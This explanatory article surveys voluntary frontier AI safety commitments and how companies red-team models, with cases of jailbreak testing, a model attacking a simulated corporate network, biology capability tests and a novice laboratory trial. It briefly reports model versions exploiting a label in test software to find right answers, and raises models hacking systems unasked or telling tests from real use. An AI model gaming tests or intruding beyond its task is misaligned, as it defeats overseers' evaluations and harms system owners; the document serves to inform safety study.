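# Red-teaming and transparency in voluntary frontier AI safety commitments

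## What are the voluntary commitments?

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by the companies that build the most capable AI models. The companies promise to test those models for serious dangers, publish some of what they find and explain how they manage the risks. Governments negotiated most of the promises, starting with the United States in July 2023, and announced them at the White House or at international summits. No parliament voted on them, but companies still report on what they do to meet them. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps a public page, last revised in July 2026, that shows which commitments its safety practices support.

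The promises concern "frontier AI". Under the definition that companies accepted in Seoul in 2024, this means highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. A model is the trained program itself, and a system is a product built around it, such as a chatbot that can search the web. The threshold rises each time someone releases a better model, so a frontier model of 2023 would not count as one today. Few companies can afford to work at this level. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu in China.

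### Four terms

Red-teaming means testing a model as an adversary would, by attacking it or trying to draw out dangerous behaviour. A tester might pose as someone planning a poisoning and rephrase a question until the model answers, or give the model hacking tools and see how far it gets into a practice network. Red-teaming can be internal (done by the company's own staff) or external (done by outsiders). Anthropic's testers look for deception, fraud, incitement to violence and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into bypassing its safeguards), among other things.

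A system card is a report that a company publishes with a new model, describing the model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. Some companies call it a model card.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it measures, which levels of risk it will not accept and what it does when a model comes near those levels. It is about the company rather than any one model. The titles vary. The index in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, includes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

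A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a company says it will require stronger safeguards or stop. For example, a company might set one at the point where a model could give real help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon. Red-teaming provides evidence on whether the model has reached that point, and the safety framework sets out how the company will respond if it has. The company might add filters, withhold the release, or strengthen security around the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let anyone who copied them run the model.

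### The White House commitments and the G7 code

Seven companies made the first set of promises to the Biden administration on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), a bulletin from the law firm Akin Gump, lists both groups. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

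The text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, has eight commitments. Shortened, the companies promise to:

1. red-team their models, internally and externally, for misuse, societal risks and national security dangers;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models against theft and leaks;
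4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help users recognise sound and images made by AI;
6. report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short and what they are and are not fit for;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop frontier AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, cancer detection and climate change among them.

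The companies that signed in July and September 2023 agreed to slightly different terms. For the July group, promises about particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 among the examples. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) sets the threshold for the September group at the company's own best model. This suited firms such as Adobe and Salesforce, which might never lead the industry and so might never have had to red-team a model under the July wording. The word "current" also makes the July wording ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the promises cover nearly every major model released since then. If it refers to the time of each release, they don't cover even the second-best model in the world.

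The administration described the commitments as a first step toward binding obligations and said that new laws and enforcement would have to follow. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The text contains no provision ending them when the president changes.

In October 2023 the G7 group of large democracies adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct, named after Japan's presidency of the group that year. It covers many of the same topics. Anthropic cites it as a reason for its red-teaming, system cards, security measures and sharing of information about risks. The code has no fixed list of signatories, but since February 2025 developers have been able to upload accounts of their own safety work to a reporting tool run by the OECD, a Paris-based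 organisation of mostly rich countries. MLex (2025) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Google supported the tool.

### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at the opening of the AI Seoul Summit, which followed the first summit at Bletchley Park in England six months earlier. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen companies that made the commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. On 7 February 2025, days before the next summit in Paris, the British government added four more, bringing the total to twenty. MLex identified them as Nvidia, the Californian start-up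 Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), showed no later change as of June 2026.

Ten of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments also signed the White House commitments. Apple is not one of the ten, and xAI signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones.

The full text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. Its preamble repeats the eight White House promises almost item for item as "current best practices", but focuses the red-teaming on severe and novel threats. The new material follows in eight numbered paragraphs, grouped under three outcomes.

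Outcome 1 is that companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their models (paragraphs I to V). They assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how they chose them. They describe the safeguards that will keep a model below those thresholds and the steps they will take if it reaches one. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the thresholds, they promise not to develop or deploy the model. Outcome 2 is accountability inside the company, which requires giving someone the job of keeping these promises and the resources to do it (paragraph VI). Outcome 3 is transparency toward outsiders, including governments, with an exception for some sensitive information (paragraphs VII and VIII).

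To show they had done all this, the companies promised to publish a safety framework by the summit in France. This was the largest change from 2023, when the White House signatories promised to test and report on models. The Seoul signatories also promised to write down in advance what test result would make them stop.

### The Chinese commitments

Zhipu was the only Chinese company on the original Seoul list. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed the domestic Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments under the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a state-guided consortium. The signatories were Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, Megvii, 01.AI, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Fourth Paradigm, Huawei, iFlytek, Ant, 360, SenseTime, MiniMax, Tencent, China Telecom's AI company and China Mobile. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are now also on the Seoul list, but DeepSeek,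 the signatory best known abroad, is not.

*Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (AGORA, 2024) is an English version of the alliance's commitments. On red-teaming, the companies promise that expert teams will rigorously test models before each release or update. For large models, they prioritize testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. This list does not include biological weapons or cyberattacks, and a company could technically keep the promise by checking that its model gives sound medical and legal answers. On transparency, the companies promise to disclose how they govern safety, to give clear information about a model's capabilities, uses and limits, and to tell the public about potential risks through model documentation or service agreements.

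Singer (2025), a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, compared the Chinese and Seoul texts in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. He found the wording so similar, and in places identical, that he thought Seoul had directly inspired the Chinese text. He also found that the Chinese text goes further on data security and includes a line on safety measures for open-source models, an area where Chinese developers are strong. But it lacks the red lines that are central to the Seoul text. The nearest thing to a threshold is a promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines", and signatories don't promise to stop if a model crosses one. Singer suggested that red lines might look too restrictive to a government eager to show that it was not overregulating its technology companies.

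A revised version appeared in Shanghai in July 2025. The bilingual text in Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) has a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and a new promise to guard against the abuse of AI in high-risk scenarios. That brings it somewhat closer to the Seoul commitments, but it no longer includes the December version's promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots.

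### The New Delhi commitments

The Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026, at the fourth summit of the series, in New Delhi. The text contains very little about danger. AI safety was not a core theme of the summit, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). The longest list of signatories, in The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), has eleven names: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere, and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

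They pledged to study how people use AI in the real economy, publishing anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit, which Switzerland is to host in Geneva in 2027, and to improve the testing of AI systems across languages, cultures and local uses. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls both pledges safety commitments, which is a broad use of the term. Testing whether a model gives worse answers in Tamil than in English is worthwhile because such a gap harms Tamil speakers, but neither pledge requires anyone to find out whether a model can help with a weapon or escape human control. Seven of the eleven companies remain Seoul signatories, so for them the New Delhi pledges are additions to their earlier commitments, which still stand.

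| Text | Date | Signatories | Red-teaming | Publication | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July and September 2023; Apple July 2024 | 16 companies | Yes, internal and external | Reports on significant new models | Companies may hold back dangerous-capability results that would be irresponsible to disclose |
| G7 Hiroshima code | October 2023 | No fixed list | Yes | Yes; companies can report through the OECD tool | Intellectual property to be protected |
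| Seoul commitments | May 2024; four additions February 2025 | 20 companies | Yes, for severe and novel threats | Safety framework and reports on models | Companies may withhold what would raise risk or reveal too much commercial information |
| Chinese commitments | December 2024; revised July 2025 | 17 companies in 2024 | Yes, before release or update | Capabilities, limits, risks and safety governance | No clause on withholding |
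| New Delhi commitments | February 2026 | At least 11 companies | No | Usage data only | Usage data anonymised and aggregated |

### What "voluntary" means

The White House, Seoul and Chinese texts set no penalty for breaking a promise and give no one the right to inspect a company's models or records. Government testers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine frontier models by agreement with the developers.

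A Seoul signatory also sets much of the standard it is judged by. It chooses its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government as appropriate, and decides for itself whether a model has crossed one. It may later change its approach if it publicly explains why. Paragraph VIII requires it to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess whether it follows its framework, so it may answer that they are not involved.

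The looseness of these commitments became clear in early 2025, when METR looked for the frameworks that the twenty Seoul signatories had promised. Eleven had published one, though xAI's was still a draft, and seven had published none. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR listed these two separately from the eleven, but it has no official standing, and nobody else was responsible for deciding whether the two companies had kept their promise.

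The Chinese commitments are voluntary only in a qualified sense. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the think tank that led the work on them, belongs to the industry ministry. Singer points out that industry pledges from the same alliance in 2019 and 2020 laid the groundwork for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so a Chinese company may well treat such a pledge as a sign of coming law. The academy has also said that it will follow up with signatories on the 2025 version through disclosure and testing. This goes further than the Seoul text, though the academy attached no penalty.

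Several Western supporters likewise expected law to follow. When the British government announced the Seoul commitments, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, thought they helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Some of that law now exists, and companies sign the EU Code of Practice to show that they comply with it, but the White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Anthropic keeps its legal and voluntary obligations in separate documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, addresses the requirements of California's SB 53 and other laws. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and the company can rewrite it at will, as it last did in February 2026.

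## What red-teaming do companies promise?

The most detailed promise to red-team is the first of the eight White House commitments. Under the White House text of July 2023, companies commit to develop "a multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" for all major public releases of new models within scope. They agree to give significant attention to five areas:

1. biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as ways in which a system could make it easier to design, acquire or use a weapon;
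2. cyber capabilities, such as help with finding and exploiting flaws in software;
3. the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems, including its capacity to control physical equipment;
4. a model's capacity to make copies of itself, or "self-replicate";
5. societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

These are very different things to test for. Weapons and hacking are things a person might do with a model's help, self-replication is something the model would do itself, and bias can do harm even when everyone uses the model as intended. A chemist who can tell whether a recipe for a nerve agent would work has no special skill at spotting discrimination in a hiring tool, which is presumably why the companies also promised to draw on "independent domain experts". The signatories noted that it might be appropriate to leave the ability to find security flaws in a product, because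 defenders can use it as well as attackers.

The companies also commit to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in the transparency reports that commitment 6 requires, and to advance research on how to interpret a model's decisions and how to make models harder to misuse.

The eight companies that signed in September 2023 accepted a slightly weaker version. The White House text they signed has them give attention to the five areas "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and red-team in line with privacy laws, regulations and their contracts. Much of this is reasonable, since Adobe, for example, doesn't need to test an image generator for biological risks. But a company often can't know whether a general-purpose model has a dangerous capability until someone tests for it, so a company that decides in advance which areas are relevant may miss a capability that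 a test would have found.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen signatories on documents the companies had made public by the end of 2024. It split the red-teaming promise into three questions: whether the company red-teams internally, whether it red-teams externally, and whether its testing covers all the listed risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for coverage. Covering the listed risks is therefore the demanding part of the promise, and a company that says only that it "red-teams its models" has told the public little about whether it keeps that promise.

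### The Seoul wording

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments again promised internal and external red-teaming, but in a single phrase and only for "severe and novel threats". They did not define "severe" or "novel", and on a strict reading a threat has to be both. The red-teaming promise no longer covers bias, although the companies still promise to prioritise research on societal risks. Governments at the same summit were more specific. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, including AI helping to build biological and chemical weapons, but the companies did not sign that statement.

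In the full text in AGORA, red-teaming appears only in the opening list of best practices, not in the numbered paragraphs. Paragraph VI, on assigning roles and resources, applies to paragraphs I to V, and paragraph VII, on public transparency, applies to paragraphs I to VI, so neither covers the opening list. A company that does no red-teaming breaks its commitment, because the signatories "affirm their commitment" to the listed practices. But companies have not promised to put anyone in charge of red-teaming or to report publicly on how they do it.

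Paragraph I covers risk assessment, which is broader than red-teaming. Companies promise to assess risk before every deployment, but only "as appropriate" before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, where people will use it, and how well the safeguards work against foreseeable misuse. They should also consider, "as appropriate", the results of internal and external evaluations. The examples of outside evaluators include independent third parties and the company's home government.

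Risk assessment can include red-teaming but does not have to. Without having anyone attack its model, a company could assess the risk before deployment by giving the model a multiple-choice exam in virology, comparing the score with that of an earlier model it considers safe, and concluding that the risk is low.

### Is it a promise to test before release?

Many readers of the White House commitments took them to be about testing before release. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a summary by an American privacy group, describes the first one as "pre-deployment AI security testing". The administration encouraged that reading in its July fact sheet, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces. In that fact sheet, the companies promise to have their systems tested for security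 "before their release", both in-house and by outsiders such as independent experts. The September fact sheet uses the same words.

The companies promise a red-teaming regime "for all major public releases", but the commitment does not explicitly say that testing must come before release. A company that began red-teaming a model only after releasing it could therefore claim to comply. That claim would be weak, for two reasons. In commitment 6 the companies promise to publish the results of adversarial testing conducted "to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment", and such an evaluation makes little sense after the model has been deployed. Under the preamble to the July text, companies must also check that a product is safe before the public gets it, partly through external testing. The September text has no such preamble, so for Adobe, Nvidia and the other six companies that signed it,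 the case for testing before release rests on commitment 6 and a White House fact sheet about them.

The White House text therefore supports the inference that companies promised red-teaming before release, and the administration stated this outright in its own summary. The inference is weaker for the Seoul commitments, which mention red-teaming without specifying when it should happen. A separate paragraph covers assessment before deployment but does not mention red-teaming, so one has to assume that the companies meant to include it. They probably did, since finding a danger after release is much less useful, especially if a company has published the model's weights and can't take them back.

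Other promises are more explicit about when testing happens. The Chinese commitments of December 2024 call for testing before each release or update. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four large developers agreed to open their models to government testers before deployment. But Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the British institute the access they had agreed to, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

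### Which models are covered?

Both White House thresholds use the ambiguous word "current". The July 2023 text sets the threshold at the industry's current frontier, and the September text sets it at the company's own current best model. Either threshold may stay fixed at its level at signing or rise with each better model.

Both readings have some support. The models that the July text names as examples suggest a fixed threshold. If the threshold moved, the promise would cover fewer and fewer of a company's models as its rivals improved, which seems a poor way to fill the gap until regulation arrives. But a frontier by its nature moves, and if the White House had wanted a fixed threshold, it could have set it at GPT-4.

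The signatories did not say how to measure which model is "more powerful", so comparing models requires a substitute measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines many measures of language models into one score. GPT-4, the strongest model when the July group signed, scores 125.8.

The first case is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in March 2025 and which was later the subject of a dispute over broken promises. It scored a record 144.9, ahead of the previous leader, OpenAI's o1, at 142.7, and Google's earlier flagship, Gemini 2.0 Pro, at 135.6. It was therefore within scope under both texts and on either reading of "current". The comparison in the July text is only with "currently released models", so it excludes o3, a stronger model that OpenAI had announced in December 2024 but did not release until April 2025.

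Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over o1 is small, however. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for the two scores overlap widely, at 142.0 to 151.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 140.1 to 147.9 for o1. A later edition of the index put the scores at 144.6 and 142.7, and the ranges still overlapped. If the July threshold moves, a company in Google's position could argue that its model only equals the frontier and so falls outside the promise. It could not make this argument under the September wording, because the range for Gemini 2.0 Pro ends at 140.0, below the range for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The September threshold is easier to apply because companies know their own models well and can compare them before release.

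Anthropic trailed the frontier when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The model scored 143.1, four points below o3 but slightly above Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 141.8. The September wording would cover Opus 4, but the July wording, which Anthropic signed, covers it only if the threshold stayed at its 2023 level. Meta, another July signatory, was further behind. Its Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.0 in April 2025, twelve points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, so if the threshold moved with the frontier, Meta had not promised to red-team the model. Yet Meta published the model's weights for download, which makes mistakes harder to correct afterwards than if a developer keeps its model on its own servers.

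A small, cheap model is the hardest case for both texts. OpenAI released GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, on the same day as the full model in August 2025. It scored 140.9 against 150.0 for GPT-5, which puts it below both the industry's frontier and OpenAI's own best. But it scored fifteen points higher than GPT-4, so in 2023 it would have been the most powerful model in the world and a clear case for red-teaming. If the threshold moves as better models are released, neither promise covers GPT-5 nano, even though the release of a better model does not reduce its ability to help someone do harm.

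| Model | Score | Above the July 2023 frontier (GPT-4, 125.8)? | Above the industry's frontier at release? | Above the company's own best at release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 144.9 | Yes | Yes, narrowly (o1, 142.7) | Yes (Gemini 2.0 Pro, 135.6) |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 143.1 | Yes | No (o3, 147.1) | Yes, narrowly (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 141.8) |
| GPT-5 nano, August 2025 | 140.9 | Yes | No (GPT-5, 150.0) | No (GPT-5, 150.0) |

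The order of releases can also affect whether a model is in scope. OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini on the same day in April 2025, with scores of 147.1 and 146.5. Both texts cover o4-mini if it is compared with the models available the day before, all of which it outscored, but neither covers it if it is compared with o3.

According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. By that measure, no company released a language model above the July threshold during roughly the first eight months of the promise, however one reads "current". Anthropic's Claude 2.1, released in November 2023, scored 117.9, below GPT-4 and slightly below Claude 2, so the September test would not have covered it either.

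The September threshold may also be hard to apply to some signatories. Wang and colleagues point out that some largely do not develop models, and a company that builds its products on other firms' models may have no best model to exceed. It is even less clear which threshold applies to Apple. In *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), the White House announced that Apple had signed "the voluntary commitments", but by then there were two versions with different thresholds. Wang and colleagues avoided these problems by scoring each company on its flagship model, though they acknowledged that other models might also be in scope.

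The Seoul definition of frontier AI is a little wider than the July wording with a moving threshold, because a model need only "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. It therefore covers Gemini 2.5 Pro without requiring a decision on whether a narrow lead counts. It arguably also covers Claude Opus 4, whose uncertainty range overlaps with o3's. It excludes GPT-5 nano.

### What the promises leave open

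Even when a model is clearly in scope and the company means to test it before release, the company still makes most of the decisions about testing. The law firm WilmerHale's note *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) observed that the White House commitment specifies no common series of tests or benchmarks. The commitment also sets no minimum duration for testing. Two companies can therefore both report that they red-teamed a model for biological risks when one gave a team of virologists two months and the other gave a contractor an afternoon.

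The signatories had a good reason not to name specific tests. They described model testing, including red-teaming, as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and a list of compulsory tests drawn up in 2023 would have become outdated. But the immature science does not explain why they left the timing of the tests implicit or did not choose a measure for their own scope clause. Wang and colleagues' two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of all scores, partly because of ambiguous wording. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify both the goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company has met it.

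Another gap is that no company promises in these texts to give testers a version of the model without its filters. A tester who can use only the finished chatbot learns how well the filters hold, but not what the model could do if someone got past them.

It is also unclear who counts as external. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report published by PBS, described some of the White House commitments as calling for third-party oversight. That overstates the red-teaming commitment, because a professor whom the company selects, pays and binds to secrecy could count as an "independent domain expert" without having any oversight role. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS, 2024), a think tank, set a higher standard when it advised the American standards agency NIST that outside testers should have sufficient access,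 independence, expertise and resources. The White House clause mentions independence and expertise only briefly, and does not mention access or resources.

The White House commitments don't require a company to withhold a model, whatever red-teaming finds. A company could learn that its model gives useful help with a chemical weapon, report that it had tested for this, and release the model anyway. The Seoul signatories promised not to deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below their thresholds. However, they set those thresholds themselves, and they did not say what a red team would have to achieve for a model to cross one.

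Changes to a model after release raise a similar difficulty. The White House promise concerns "new models", and it is unclear whether an old model counts as new when a company gives it web search or control of a computer, although tool use is among the five areas. UK AISI has suggested testing again when, for example, developers link new tools to a model or tune it for a specialised field, or when outside research gives users new ways to draw out its abilities.

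The White House commitment applies to public releases, so it mostly does not cover models that a company uses only internally. How far the Seoul commitments cover these models depends on whether internal use counts as "deploying", a word the signatories did not define. If it does not, only the assessments before and during training apply, and companies do those "as appropriate". A model that is never released to the public can still write code for the company, run its experiments or try to access systems it is not authorized to use.

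The newest voluntary commitment comes closer to addressing that last worry. President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether the models behave as their makers intend) during both training and deployment, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also agreed to ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Each company will work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who will assess whether these controls function. The accord has no single testing method or common auditor, though the companies plan to meet regularly to develop standards. Monitoring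 during training applies earlier than any promise about public releases can, but a company can monitor a model closely without red-teaming it.

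## How is red-teaming for severe threats done?

The commitments let each company choose its red-teaming method, but the system cards and testers' reports of 2026 describe much the same routine. A red team picks a way the model could contribute to a disaster and tests the model with and without its safeguards. The team tries hard to bring out everything the model can do, then compares the results with a threshold. The company decides whether to release the model and with what protections.

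### One exercise, step by step

OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra for biological dangers is a good example because the company published most of the scores in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which came out with the model on 3 September.

The first step is to choose a scenario. In OpenAI's main one, a novice tries to create a known biological threat with the model's help. A model that can meaningfully assist such a person reaches OpenAI's High threshold. Testing this directly would mean asking a volunteer to make a weapon, so OpenAI tests the model on what it thinks usually stops novices. It hypothesizes that the main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge (know-how that people pick up at the bench and seldom write down) and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. It therefore gives the model four sets of questions about these skills. If the main obstacle is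 something else, such as obtaining materials, a high score is much weaker evidence of danger.

Next, the testers choose which version of the model to use. The public version refuses many questions about biology, so its score depends on how often it refuses as well as on its ability. One solution is to test a "helpful-only" version, without the usual training to refuse. OpenAI used one for its higher threshold, Critical, which covers helping an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat. For the four novice tests, it scored the ordinary model twice, the second time counting every refusal as a correct answer. The second score deliberately overestimates the model's ability, because the model would surely have got some of those questions wrong.

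The testers then try to bring out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. OpenAI tried different prompts and scaffolding, software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps. It acknowledges that the results are a lower bound on what the model can do, since longer runs or further training could bring out more. Users will also have months to find techniques that the testers missed.

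The next step is to compare the results with a threshold. OpenAI based its thresholds for the novice tests on how human experts performed. For three of the four, it used roughly the 80th percentile of expert scores.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
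| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds on the generous count but only two on the strict one. The tacit-knowledge result depends on how refusals, about a quarter of the answers, are counted. OpenAI suspects that this test and the one on unpublished protocols are nearly saturated (unable to distinguish between strong models), and it may retire both. Astra would then be above the threshold on one remaining test and below it on the other. OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution and said that laboratory studies might eventually change that conclusion.

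Astra fell short of the Critical threshold in all four current tests, with and without its training to refuse. These thresholds are less settled, however. OpenAI calls them preliminary, and for three of the four it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Tests can also contain unintended clues. In one older test, the model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI is retiring that test partly because some interim versions of the model worked out from a label in the test software that only one of the five was right.

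The last step is deciding whether to release the model. A developer can still release a model that reaches a threshold. OpenAI rated Astra High for biology and Critical for cybersecurity, a level none of its earlier models had reached, and released it with stronger safeguards. The Seoul commitments allow this, but the public's safety then depends on how well those safeguards work, which the biology questions do not measure.

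### Three kinds of test

Red teams test what the model can do, whether its safeguards withstand attack, and whether it acts against its instructions unprompted. These tests need different set-ups. A capability test works best with the safeguards off, because refusals hide ability, while a safeguard test needs them on. A test of the model's own conduct works only if the model behaves as it would in real use, which is hard to arrange if it can distinguish the test from real use.

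How much one answer matters also depends on the others. Whether users can get past a model's filters matters enormously if the model can give substantial help with weapons, but hardly at all if it can give none. Good filters against malicious users do little to stop a model from breaking into a computer without being asked to while it carries out a legitimate task.

### A simulated network attack

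Capability tests can be more realistic in cybersecurity than in biology, because testers can build a practice network and let the model attack it. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes such a test from April 2026. The institute had long used short hacking puzzles, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level ones, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each puzzle tests only one skill, and a real attack requires combining dozens of steps.

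For that purpose the institute built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. The testers gave the model access to the network, explicitly told it to attack, and allowed it 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

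Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. At a true rate of 7%, a model would succeed three or more times in only about one of every 40 sets of ten attempts, and at 65% it would succeed three or fewer times equally rarely. Statisticians conventionally rule out only rates that would make the result rarer than that. If a company had set its threshold at success in half of all attempts, this test could not have shown which side of it Mythos Preview was on. Opus 4.6 never finished in ten attempts, but a model with a true success rate of 30% would also fail all ten in about one of every 35 sets. The average number of steps is a better basis for comparing the two models because it uses information from every attempt.

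Even the low end of the range would be worrying, because an attacker with a 7% chance of success per attempt has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, as long as the failures don't alert anyone. The test network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so failures couldn't alert anyone there. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. However, the model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker willing to pay for more tokens might do better than the testers did.

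In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. The improvement was probably real, because the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulated attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck on its own. A red team's findings can therefore go out of date even when the model's name stays the same.

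OpenAI addressed the lack of defences by testing Astra on real, well-protected software in a laboratory. Its experts supervised the model but were not allowed to give it ideas. OpenAI reports that Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, reported less alarming results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest, and Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The difference may come from the choice of targets or from how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. OpenAI let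 Astra direct up to 64 subagents, further AI agents that work on parts of the task.

### Novices in a laboratory

To measure how much a model helps a person, evaluators have to compare how people do with and without it, because question sets and simulated networks do not show this. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions, working without human guidance on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff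 who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four people in the group with models completed all three (5.2%), against five in the group without (6.6%). The researchers had expected far more successes, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The result is compatible with models reducing the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

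There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it.
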